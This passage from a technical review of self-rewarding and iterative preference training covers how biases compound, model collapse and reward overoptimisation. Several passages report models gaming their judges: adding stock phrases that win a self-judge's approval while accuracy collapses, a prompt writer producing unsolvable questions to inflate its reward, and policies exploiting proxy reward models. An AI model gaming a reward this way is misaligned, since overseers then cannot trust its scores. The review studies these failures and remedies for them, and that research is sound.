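If the developer keeps $\pi_0$ as the reference model and the judge stays the same, every round has the same optimum, $\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$ up to a constant. Flattery would stay at 15 per cent however many rounds were run. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes the choice of reference model as a way to control regularisation. A fixed reference limits the policy's total distance from its starting point, while a reference updated each round limits only how far the policy moves in that round.

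*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) gives a simple limit on that distance. The best policy $\pi^*$ must score at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model does, and the reference model pays no KL penalty. Rearranging this gives

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]\le\frac{\Delta r}{\beta},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the gain in average reward. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the divergence cannot exceed 10. With resets, $T$ rounds act like one round with weight $\beta/T$, so the limit after eight rounds is 80.

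A fixed reference also makes it easier to recover from a bad judge. If the developer replaces the judge, the next optimum depends only on the new scores. With resets, the exponent sums the scores from every round, so an old judge's bias remains in the policy until later training counteracts it. But a fixed reference limits real improvements as much as it limits errors.

### When the model rewards its own confidence

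In self-rewarding, the judge changes along with the policy. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses a simplified version in which the reward is the log-probability that the current policy gives to an answer, $r_t(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta=1$ and the policy gives one answer a probability of 60 per cent and another 40 per cent, each round squares the odds between them. The probability of the more likely answer rises to 69, then 84, then 96 per cent. If that answer is a common misconception, the model gives it almost every time after three rounds.

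The paper's theorems describe how reliably this process works with limited data. They measure a policy by its condition number,

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*$ is the policy's most likely complete answer to the prompt. If that answer always has a probability of 0.5, the condition number is 2, and if it always has a probability of 0.01, the condition number is 100.

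One round can easily fail when the starting policy is unsure. The paper counts a prompt as a failure if the trained model gives even its most likely answer a probability of one half or less. On the hardest problems, no self-rewarding method trained on $n$ pairs of answers can bring the failure rate below roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose from. If $\kappa_0\log|\Pi|=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, this limit is about 10 per cent. Halving it takes four times as much data.

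For $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each, the paper proves that the share of prompts on which the top answer has a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\Big),\qquad q=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}.$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that any top answer has in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and its runner-up. Both terms fall at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, the usual rate at which statistical error shrinks with more data. The last term contains the effect of a poor start, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $n=10{,}000$ and $c=0.01$, each further round divides this effect by about 3.3.

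Under the paper's definitions, this fading can at most halve the bound, however many rounds are run. The definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, and the fading term is never larger than the constant term.

The bound is also less informative for long answers. If every token of a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. With 10,000 pairs, the bound then exceeds 100 per cent unless the runner-up is much less likely than the top answer.

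The biggest limitation for alignment is that the "optimal" response in these theorems is the model's own most likely one. The paper acknowledges that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". The theorems therefore guarantee that the model will be confident, but not that its answers will be correct or its values good. Yuan and colleagues' loop used a different signal, in which the model scored its answers against written instructions.

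*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of training "sharpening", which moves probability towards answers the model already rates highly. Sharpening can't add information, but it can make the model's existing knowledge easier to use. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable one can be extremely hard. Training on the best of many samples does some of that search in advance.

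Huang and colleagues tested the idea with seven models and six tasks, drawing 50 answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest log-probability. This often worked better than greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. On a set of mathematics problems, one small model also assigned noticeably higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. The researchers say their approach assumes the most likely answer is a useful one. Their tests support this assumption for reasoning tasks, but they did not test it for honesty or harmlessness.

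### The gap between generating and verifying

A model that judges itself can improve only if it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation–verification gap as

$$\mathrm{gap}=J(\text{answers after self-filtering})-J(\text{all answers}),$$

where $J$ is average true quality. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a simpler version that compares the accuracy of one selected answer with that of an ordinary sample.

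Suppose a model is right half the time, and its judge accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Two-thirds of the accepted answers are then right, a gap of about 17 percentage points over the model's own accuracy. If the judge's errors are random, filtering again after training raises accuracy to 80 per cent. But if the judge always accepts the same wrong answers, every answer that survives round one will pass again in round two, so the gap falls to zero and a third of the answers are still wrong.

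Song and colleagues' results look more like the case with systematic errors. They ran a self-improvement loop on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the gap almost disappeared within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The models became more likely to produce a right answer in a few samples but less likely to produce one in many. The researchers suggest that training removed some rare correct answers because the models failed to recognise them as correct.

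The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions, where checking an answer requires the same knowledge as giving it, the gap stayed below 1 percentage point for every Qwen-2 model. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering nearly tripled the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model, from 8.8 to 25.8 per cent, but smaller models could not check their answers well enough to improve. These were pretrained models from 2024 or earlier, and current models may be better at checking. Song and colleagues found that, with a suitable checking method, the gap relative to the room for improvement grew with pretraining compute.

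The trivia result suggests that self-judging will do little to correct false beliefs, because a model that has never learned a fact can't check it. Self-judging may work better for instructions such as "mention one specific weakness", which the model can check by reading the answer. An outside judge could also help, since a stronger verifier produced a larger gap for the same generator in Song and colleagues' tests.

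### Model collapse without a judge

Errors can build up even when nobody selects the answers. Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse in *Nature* in 2024, mainly as a danger for models trained on internet text that earlier models had written. In model collapse, common patterns become more common and rare ones disappear. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) summarises three sources of error: samples are finite, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best version of the model.

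Finite samples alone can cause this. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's outputs is a certain kind of answer, and the next model trains on a random sample of 1,000 outputs. There is a 37 per cent chance that the sample contains none of these answers. Even a model that copied the sample's proportions perfectly would then never produce one, and neither would its successors. If every round works this way, the chance of losing that kind of answer within ten rounds is 84 per cent.

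If a model is repeatedly trained on its own outputs without new real data, theory predicts that it will eventually produce only one outcome. Each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its starting probability, so the result depends on luck rather than on a preference for any feature.

### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) finds that collapse depends on discarding the old data and no longer occurs when models train on the original data together with all the synthetic data made since.

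A model that only estimates an average shows why. Suppose the first model uses one batch of real data, and each later model uses new batches of the same size. Suppose also that a biased filter shifts the average of each synthetic batch by $d$ from the model that wrote it. After ten synthetic rounds, the errors are:

| Data for each new model | Random error (variance, first model = 1) | Total shift |
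|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 11 | $10d$ |
| Original data and all synthetic batches | 1.6 | $2d$ |
| Half latest synthetic, half fresh real data | 1.3 | $d$ |

With accumulation, each new batch is a smaller part of the total. The variance never exceeds about 1.64. The shift grows much more slowly than with replacement, but it never stops growing. Mixing in a constant share of real data stops both from growing.

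Later work has added similar conditions. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data. Accumulating data or adding fresh real data can slow this loss. But according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), accumulating a large amount of synthetic data can still leave a model worse than one trained only on real data.

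*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies models that label data for their successors, which is closer to using a judge. The labels determine which input variables the next model keeps. Accumulating labels helps only if the pooled labels still rank the relevant variables above the irrelevant ones. If bias has reversed the ranking, more data makes the wrong ranking more certain.

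*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) extends the theory to groups of models that train on one another's outputs. Errors stay under control if every model that a given model learns from can trace its data back to a stable source, such as real data or a frozen model. A single exception can cause collapse, as in the paper's example of a model that learns from both a stable source and a model that trains only on itself. Having several AI models teach one another therefore doesn't protect a loop unless each model's data traces back to a stable source. A frozen model counts as stable even if it is wrong, so this condition limits the growth of errors but doesn't ensure good values.

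### What selection adds

In alignment training, a judge selects the answers, so each round pushes the model toward what the judge prefers. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed a loop of this kind in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, inspired by image generators that offer users several versions of a picture. The model produces $K$ candidates, and a user picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the candidate's score. The next model is trained on the selected candidates with ordinary supervised training, without access to the rejected candidates or the scores.

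When $K$ is very large, each round multiplies the model's probabilities by $e^{r}$, up to a constant. After $t$ rounds, the result is the same as one round of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\beta=1/t$. The average reward rises until the model produces only outputs with the highest reward. Filtering answers and training on what remains can therefore compound a bias, just as preference training does.

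This growth is slower when there are fewer candidates to choose from. If a feature appears in 10 per cent of outputs and earns a bonus of 0.5, selection from a very large set raises its share as in the first example, to 45 per cent after four rounds and 86 per cent after eight. The share reaches only 22 per cent after four rounds and 41 per cent after eight when the user chooses between two candidates.

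Mixing in real data at every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the real distribution, but it does not improve the selector's preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested this with CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. When selection followed the normal preferences, the model produced more and more aeroplanes, the most preferred class. When an attacker manipulated the selection, a limited amount of real data did not offset the effect.

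*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which the selector's preferences also change. After each round, users come to prefer what the model has recently shown them. With only synthetic data, almost any output can come to dominate if it starts with a large enough advantage, which the paper calls "winner lock-in". The final result then depends on the loop's starting point rather than on which output was best.

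This is probably the closest theoretical match to a self-rewarding loop, where each update changes both the answers and the judge. It also resembles the damaged self-judging model in Zhu and colleagues' control experiment.

Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the loop reaches the same final state wherever it starts. However, their proof uses a very cautious estimate of how strongly each round can amplify a difference. If users choose as sharply as in Ferbach and colleagues' model, the proof guarantees this result only when synthetic data make up less than 1 per cent of the training mix, though the true threshold may be much higher.

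### Recycling data and carrying the weights forward

A loop can reuse a model's outputs without continuing to train the same parameters. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of these two practices using OPT-125M, a very small language model. In each of 50 generations, the latest model wrote continuations of the same 1,000 passages of technical text. One version of the experiment then trained the original model on these continuations, while the other trained the latest model on them.

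The researchers converted the models' responses to a fixed set of test prompts into embeddings of 384 numbers and measured the spread of the embeddings on a logarithmic scale. The spread fell by 151 on this scale when training restarted from the original model and by 1,537 when the weights carried forward. Averaged over the 384 dimensions, the embeddings lost about a third of their variance in the first case and 98 per cent in the second.

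Recycled data alone therefore caused some loss of variety, but continuing from the latest weights made it far worse. This may be partly because those weights were trained more in total. By generation 50, they had been through 250 passes over synthetic data, compared with five for the restarted model. A second, more conservative measure fell by 142 with restarts but only by 2.4 with weights carried forward. Gu and colleagues explain that this measure can miss early collapse, but the main result still depends on one way of measuring variety.

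SynPO restarts from the initial model in every round, while Self-Rewarding continues from the latest one. The *SIGMA* result suggests that restarting should preserve more variety, although neither version of that experiment used a judge or included real data in the training mix.

### Which assumptions fit alignment loops?

| Result | What fits alignment loops | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of a constant bias | Many loops train each round from the latest policy | Every round reaches its exact optimum |
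| *Why Self-Rewarding Works* | The same model answers and supplies the reward | The reward is log-probability, not a judgement of quality |
| Generation–verification gap | The model filters its own answers | The tests have right and wrong answers |
| Model collapse | New data come from earlier models | The model imitates all its data, as in pretraining |
| Curated loops | A selector decides what the model trains on | The experiments mostly involve images, and the limits assume endless rounds |
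| *SIGMA* | The prompts are fixed and the answers are new | There is no selection, and the model is tiny |

The formula for a constant bias is the most useful of these for published alignment loops, because it makes predictions for three or four rounds, whereas much of the collapse theory describes the long run. It also needs the fewest assumptions about the data. Its main weakness is that it assumes an exact optimum, so it is better for warning which way a model will drift than for forecasting how far.

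The argument for accumulating data applies less easily to preference pairs than to pretraining text. The model can still imitate old text, but a preference pair only compares two answers, and it goes out of date as the policy changes. Keeping old pairs may therefore slow both the growth of a bias and useful learning.

All these results also assume a fixed set of prompts or have no prompts at all, so they don't cover a loop that generates its own. In such a loop, a kind of request can disappear from training, just as a rare answer can. Other training could then change the policy's behaviour on those requests as a side effect, with no examples left to correct it.

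## Why do gains stop or reverse, and what has prevented it?

The compounding formula predicts that a loop will drift towards whatever its judge overrates, but most published loops stop after three or four rounds, before a slow decline would become obvious. A few teams have trained for longer, or with weaker judges and filters, until quality fell. The causes differed, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, programming and factual questions, where researchers can check the answers and detect a decline that a biased judge would miss.

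### A third round that undoes the first two

Chen and colleagues ran their implicit-reward loop, which they call DICE, for a third round. They did the same with a self-judging baseline, in which the model scored its own answers using Yuan and colleagues' judging instructions. Both loops started from models that had already been through DPO. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

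| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, self-judging | 18.20% | 20.30% | 21.80% | 16.86% |
| Llama 3 8B, DICE | 18.20% | 25.08% | 27.55% | 20.61% |
| Zephyr 7B, self-judging | 12.69% | 15.36% | 14.14% | 13.95% |
| Zephyr 7B, DICE | 12.69% | 19.03% | 20.71% | 14.02% |

The self-judging Llama model ended below its starting point. The DICE models stayed above theirs, but the third round erased about three-quarters of Llama's gain and more than four-fifths of Zephyr's. Raw win rates also fell in round 3, so the length adjustment doesn't explain the decline.

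Chen and colleagues used the same prompts in every round and suspect, but did not test, that new ones would help. SynPO used new prompts and kept improving for four rounds, but it also restarted from its initial model each time and learned from GPT-4 Turbo's answers. R-Zero also generated new questions in every round, yet its mathematics score fell in the fourth, so new prompts alone are probably not enough to sustain gains.

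Chen and colleagues tested a form of anchor data by mixing some of the original preference pairs into each round. The best mix was half old pairs for Zephyr and one-tenth for Llama. Compared with using only generated pairs, this raised the best win rate in the first two rounds from 18.9 to 20.7 per cent for Zephyr and from 26.9 to 27.6 per cent for Llama. On Arena-Hard, Llama scored 39.1 either way. The mix stayed the same across rounds, so the DICE models that declined in round 3 had the old pairs in their training data. Old preference pairs lose much of their value once the policy has changed, which may be why adding them helped so little. Zephyr did worse when trained only on the old pairs, with its win rate falling from 13.4 to 5.0 per cent in the second round.

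### Losing variety while scores rise

A benchmark score can also improve while the model loses abilities that later rounds will need. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, called this "self-improvement reversal". They studied problem-solving tasks, such as mathematics, in models trained by methods such as iterative preference learning. Models with higher pass@1 scores (the share of problems solved in one attempt) gave less diverse answers and generalised less well to unfamiliar kinds of problem.

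Training can raise a model's first-try score while reducing the number of problems it can solve in several tries. Suppose that before training, a model solves each of 100 problems with probability 0.3. It gets about 30 right on the first try and would solve nearly all of them in 16 tries. After training, it always solves 50 of the problems and never solves the others. Its first-try score has risen from about 30 to 50, but the number it can solve in 16 tries has fallen from nearly 100 to 50. The next round of training can't reinforce correct answers to the other 50 problems, because the model no longer produces any. Song and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their experiments on the generation–verification gap.

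Generated questions can become less varied in the same way. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran R-Zero in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* and measured the variety of its questions by counting distinct two-word sequences. The measure fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then rose again, but the questions were also becoming much longer, and longer texts contain more distinct two-word sequences. The researchers think the questions also became harder mainly because they were longer, rather than because they required deeper reasoning.

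Their remedy, R-Few, adds a small number of human examples to R-Zero. The proposer receives zero to five of them for each question it generates. The solver trains on human and generated questions of medium difficulty, with extra weight on the human ones. The human examples come from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions mined from the web, so 1 per cent is about 2,300 examples and 5 per cent about 11,600. The scores below are averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning, all with checkable answers.

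| Model | Start | R-Zero | R-Few, 1% | R-Few, 5% | General-Reasoner, all of WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9 | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

Under R-Few, the variety and length of the questions stayed stable. The higher scores don't show how much better questions helped, because the solver also trained directly on the human examples. When the researchers didn't train the proposer, the 8-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score fell from 71.0 to 68.0, close to R-Zero's 67.6. (The paper's text gives a smaller drop than its results table.) Human examples therefore seem to work best when the proposer also learns from the solver's results.

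Ordinary documents may provide some of the same benefit. SPICE, which bases its questions on a large collection of texts, reported 51.4 for the smaller model, ahead of R-Few, and 55.4 for the larger one, between the two versions of R-Few.

Developers also gain some control by choosing the examples. When Yu and colleagues drew them from a single subject, scores generally rose most in that subject. A developer worried that the generated prompts might omit certain situations, such as requests for advice about a friend in danger, could include human-written examples of them, though Yu and colleagues did not test prompts of that kind.

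### Optimising too far against one reward model

As training optimises a policy harder against a reward model, the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers matter more. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the policies with the gold model. With enough optimisation, the gold score peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

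For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]}.$$

Here $R$ is the gain over the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gain peaks at $\log d=a/b-1$ and falls back to zero at $\log d=a/b$, where $d$ is $e$ times as large as at the peak, so the KL divergence is $e^2\approx7.4$ times as large. With $a=0.6$ and $b=0.2$, for example, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of about 55 and is back to zero at about 400.

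The curve is fairly flat near its peak. Stopping at half or twice the best divergence loses less than 8 per cent of the maximum gain, so a developer doesn't need to find the peak exactly. But a loop that resets its reference model and checks only the proxy score could go far past the peak without any visible sign of trouble.

Two safeguards, a larger policy and a KL penalty, did little in these experiments. Larger policies performed better overall, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about as large as for smaller policies, and their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence. The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, which made it equivalent to stopping early. In an online discussion of the paper, Leo Gao said that the KL penalty result was sensitive to the training settings and that the team was less confident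 in it than in the others.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the measure of true quality. The same curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic. Adding a correction for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The models had therefore learned to exploit more than length.

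More preference data allows more optimisation before quality falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a law that includes the amount of data used to train the proxy. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in performance. It also held across model sizes, noise levels and two ways of optimising the policy.

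All these experiments treat the gold model's or GPT-4's verdict as correct. Gao points out that such a setup ignores any mismatch between the labels and what people want, which may be the harder part of the problem.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

If the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers, one solution is to label the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao predicted that this would fix only some of the errors. New labels can correct errors on kinds of answers the reward model had never seen. But the retrained model has random errors of its own, and picking the highest-scoring of many answers always favours those whose scores happen to be too high.

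Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran this procedure for four rounds on general instructions, most of which have no single right answer. The policy was a very small Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion supplied the labels. In each round:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
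2. The gold model marks the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers train a new reward model on the labelled pairs.
4. They optimise a policy against it by reinforcement learning.

The experiments varied which rounds' data the reward model trained on, whether it was combined with earlier reward models, and where the policy started each round.

| Choice | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
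| Preference data | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all data from all rounds | Using all the data worked best, and sampling was slightly better than using the latest round |
| Reward | Latest reward model; average or minimum of all their scores; average of their parameters | Little difference with the 70-million-parameter reward models; with the larger ones, the average and minimum scores came close to pooling all the data by round 4 |
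| Starting policy | Original fine-tuned model; latest policy; a blend of the two | The original model was the most reliable |

In the first round, the gold score became negative once the divergence passed about 200. By round 4, with the policy restarting from the original model, every way of combining the data kept the score positive even at high divergence. Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every version. This fits Gao's prediction, but the experiment did not separate the two kinds of error.

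Much of the benefit of pooling probably came from having more data. By round 4, the pooled reward model had 4,000 labelled pairs, while the other two had 1,000. The fixed-size sample shows that older data help a little even when the total amount of data is the same.

The choice of starting policy mattered most when an earlier round had already gone wrong. A policy that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in round 2, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds 3 and 4. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy: the policy's answers had become too uniform for further training to change much. Starting from a blend improved the average from round to round, but the worst runs did not recover. Restarting from the original model avoided the problem but discarded useful changes along with harmful ones. In the *SIGMA* experiment, restarting also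 preserved variety.

The results are more encouraging for loops with outside labels than for self-rewarding ones. Here, the same gold model labelled new answers in every round and was correct by definition. A developer could come close to this by buying new human labels each round, but a model that judges itself gets no such correction. Wolf and colleagues also found a remaining fault that average scores can hide. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold rewards moved apart again at high divergence, so the highest-scoring answers are worth checking separately.

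### When reward rises and accuracy falls

In the GSM8K experiment described earlier, Rentschler and Roberts rewarded the model according to the log-probability of a "Yes" when it was asked whether its own answer was correct. They kept training well past the point where accuracy had levelled off, and accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had begun to repeat its final answer and to add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which made a "Yes" more likely.

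Freezing the judge did not reliably prevent accuracy from declining. With frozen copies of SmolLM3 and Gemma 3 as judges, accuracy still peaked and then fell. In Zhu and colleagues' control experiment, however, freezing the judge prevented nearly all of the later damage. A frozen judge doesn't get worse, but it keeps its existing weaknesses, and with enough training the policy can learn to exploit them.

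A panel of judges failed too. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of the model itself and three frozen models from other families. This smoothed the reward curve, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy learned to produce wording that most of the judges accepted.

Anchor data largely prevented the decline in accuracy. For a random share of the training prompts, the researchers put the correct answer into the judge's instructions before asking whether the model's answer was correct. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10 per cent of prompts and declined only slightly when they did it for 1 per cent.

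Using the logarithm of the judge's probability as the reward may help explain why so few prompts with true answers were enough. Suppose that, without the true answer, the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 95 per cent for an honest, correct solution and 99 per cent for a wrong one with persuasive stock phrases. The persuasive solution's reward is then higher by $\log(0.99/0.95)\approx0.04$. When the judge has the true answer, the probabilities might be 99 per cent for the honest solution and 1 per cent for the persuasive one, whose reward is now lower by $\log(0.99/0.01)\approx4.6$. If 1 per cent of prompts have true answers, the persuasive solution's average loss of 0.046 just outweighs its average gain of 0.041. At 10 per cent, the loss is about 12 times the gain. The policy isn't shown which prompts have true answers, so it can't behave well on those alone.

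This result comes from one small model and one mathematics dataset. A developer has no single correct answer to give the judge for a question such as what to tell a sister about her dull novel. Showing the judge an answer that people have reviewed, or a note on what a good answer must include, might have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test that.

In another experiment, closer to alignment, Rentschler and Roberts trained a model on 1,600 reading-comprehension questions. They rewarded it both for matching the known answer and for giving an answer that the judge found was supported by the supplied passage. On passages that contradict common knowledge, where the task is to answer from the passage, the model scored 70.4 per cent, compared with 61.8 for a model rewarded only for matching known answers. Its average accuracy on held-out questions from the training sources was lower,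 at 57.0 per cent against 62.1. Verified labels and a judge can therefore complement each other, although this experiment did not test whether the combination keeps working over very long training.

### When the prompt writer exploits the judge

Parts of a loop other than the policy can also exploit a weak judge. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained one Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to write factual questions, answer them with a search tool, and judge the answers. As in R-Zero, the reward for writing questions favoured medium difficulty. It was higher when the judge's verdicts on several answers to the same question were mixed.

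When the researchers left the judge untrained, the questions got harder in the first rounds and the answers then improved. By the third cycle, the prompt writer was producing extremely difficult or unsolvable questions. These were also too hard for the judge, so its verdicts became almost random. The prompt writer was rewarded for questions that drew mixed verdicts, and random verdicts are about as mixed as possible, so it earned high rewards for useless questions and the policy stopped improving.

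Training the judge in every round on questions and answers from the loop greatly reduced this problem. Accuracy rose for longer but still levelled off after several rounds. In another run, the researchers added verified data, equal in size to 1 per cent of an existing search dataset, to the judge's training in the third round. This raised the policy's accuracy further.

The judge's training method may explain the plateau. According to the paper, the judge learns to match reference verdicts taken from its own earlier judgements. This can make the judge more consistent, but it can't correct an error it has always made, whereas verified data can. Meta-Rewarding also trained a model to judge using its own judgements, and the model developed a strong bias towards high scores.

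These are factual questions with short answers, and most of the comparisons are graphs of results from a single model. The results support retraining the judge as a way to delay the decline, but not as a replacement for outside data.

### Filtering tasks before they enter training

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have focused too much on the reward and too little on which tasks enter the training data. In their loop, Qwen3-4B acts as both the prompt writer, which writes short Python programs, and the policy, which predicts what they print. The policy's reward either depends on the program's real output (a grounded reward) or is the share of 16 answers that match (an agreement reward). The prompt writer receives a higher reward for tasks the policy gets wrong, judged against either the real output or the output the prompt writer claims.

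A filter runs every program twice and admits it only if it works and prints the same thing both times. The untrained model predicted about 14 per cent of outputs correctly. These are the results after training:

| Answer used for the prompt writer's reward | Policy's reward | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | 71% | 0.2% |
| Real output | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% |
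| Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% |
| Claimed output | Real output | not tested | 0.6% |

With the filter, even the agreement reward worked, although it contains no information about the truth. Every version collapsed when the filter was removed. The policy trained on the agreement reward learned to give the same answer 16 times, whether or not it was correct. Under the grounded reward, the training data filled with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering, so there was no stable answer to learn.

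A grounded reward can prevent collapse without a filter when the tasks can't be ambiguous, which is an exception to the claim that no reward is enough on its own. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operations, where every valid program has exactly one whole-number result. Accuracy started at about 53 per cent. Without the filter, models with the grounded reward finished at 50 and 58 per cent, while those with the agreement reward fell to 38 and 18 per cent.

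Giving the prompt writer more information did not help when the policy's reward was poor. Without the filter, the policy trained on agreement collapsed sooner when the prompt writer was rewarded using real outputs than when it relied on claimed outputs. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the prompt writer producing cleaner programs when rewarded using real outputs, which brought the policy's answers into agreement more quickly.

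To find out how strict the filter must be, the researchers let a share of the rejected programs through, using agreement as the policy's reward:

| Share of rejected programs admitted | Accuracy on held-out programs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

The gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training tasks was a much earlier warning sign. It jumped from 0.16 to 0.44 when only 5 per cent of the rejected programs got through. A developer who watched only a broader test that mixed several kinds of task would have missed the collapse, because the test score was still slightly above its starting level when 40 per cent got through.

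Even a 5 per cent leak may not be safe. When Pu and colleagues trained with the strict filter for 150 steps and then loosened it to allow a 5 per cent leak, accuracy at step 500 was 48.1 per cent, compared with 68.6 per cent when they kept the strict filter throughout. The same leak had only a small effect when it was present from the start. These findings are hard to reconcile, so the results may vary considerably between runs.

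A strict filter can also leave too little to train on. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the generated programs were both valid and suitably difficult, and learning stalled. Admitting more bad programs didn't help, and the researchers suggest adding tasks from outside the loop. R-Few's human examples are one way to do that.

The filter needs no human labels, but it does need a computer that can run the program. No equivalent test can establish whether a moral dilemma is well posed. The closest evidence on open-ended tasks comes from SCOPE, where removing the judge's checks on tasks eliminated one model's gains. A model-based filter can therefore help, but unlike a program, it can miss the same flaws the prompt writer missed.

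### Pairs that successive models rank differently

Even with good prompts, a self-judging model will mislabel some of the pairs it trains on. *CREAM* (2024) uses disagreement between the current model and its predecessor as a sign of unreliable labels. Both models rank the same set of answers by their implicit rewards. If they put nine out of ten possible pairs in the same order, the consistency $C$ is 0.9. The method averages $C$ over the prompts and trains on a mixture of each label and its reverse:

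$$C\,\ell(y_w,y_l)+(1-C)\,\ell(y_l,y_w),$$

where $\ell(y_w,y_l)$ is the DPO loss for preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$. As in DP3O, softening the labels limits how far apart training pushes the two answers. When the two models disagree more, the limit is lower and the policy changes less.

The researchers compared this with two ordinary self-rewarding loops on Llama 3, one that used implicit rewards and one that asked the model to score its own answers. The figures below are averages over GSM8K and four multiple-choice tests, all with checkable answers.

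| Method | Start | After first round of preference training | After second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding by prompted scores | 80.2% | 77.6% | 77.2% |
| Self-rewarding by implicit reward | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| *CREAM* | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% |

On GSM8K, the implicit-reward loop fell from 78.4 to 77.5 per cent, while *CREAM* rose to 81.7. The gains are modest, but *CREAM* finished ahead of both alternatives on all five tests. The experiment covers only two rounds of preference training, so it can't show whether the method would prevent a decline like the one DICE had in its third round.

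Agreement between successive models is also a limited measure of reliability, because the newer model starts from the older one's parameters and will usually share its biases. If both prefer flattering advice, they will agree in ranking it higher, and *CREAM* will treat those labels as reliable. It is better suited to correcting unstable judgements than to finding systematic biases.

### Which remedies have the best evidence?

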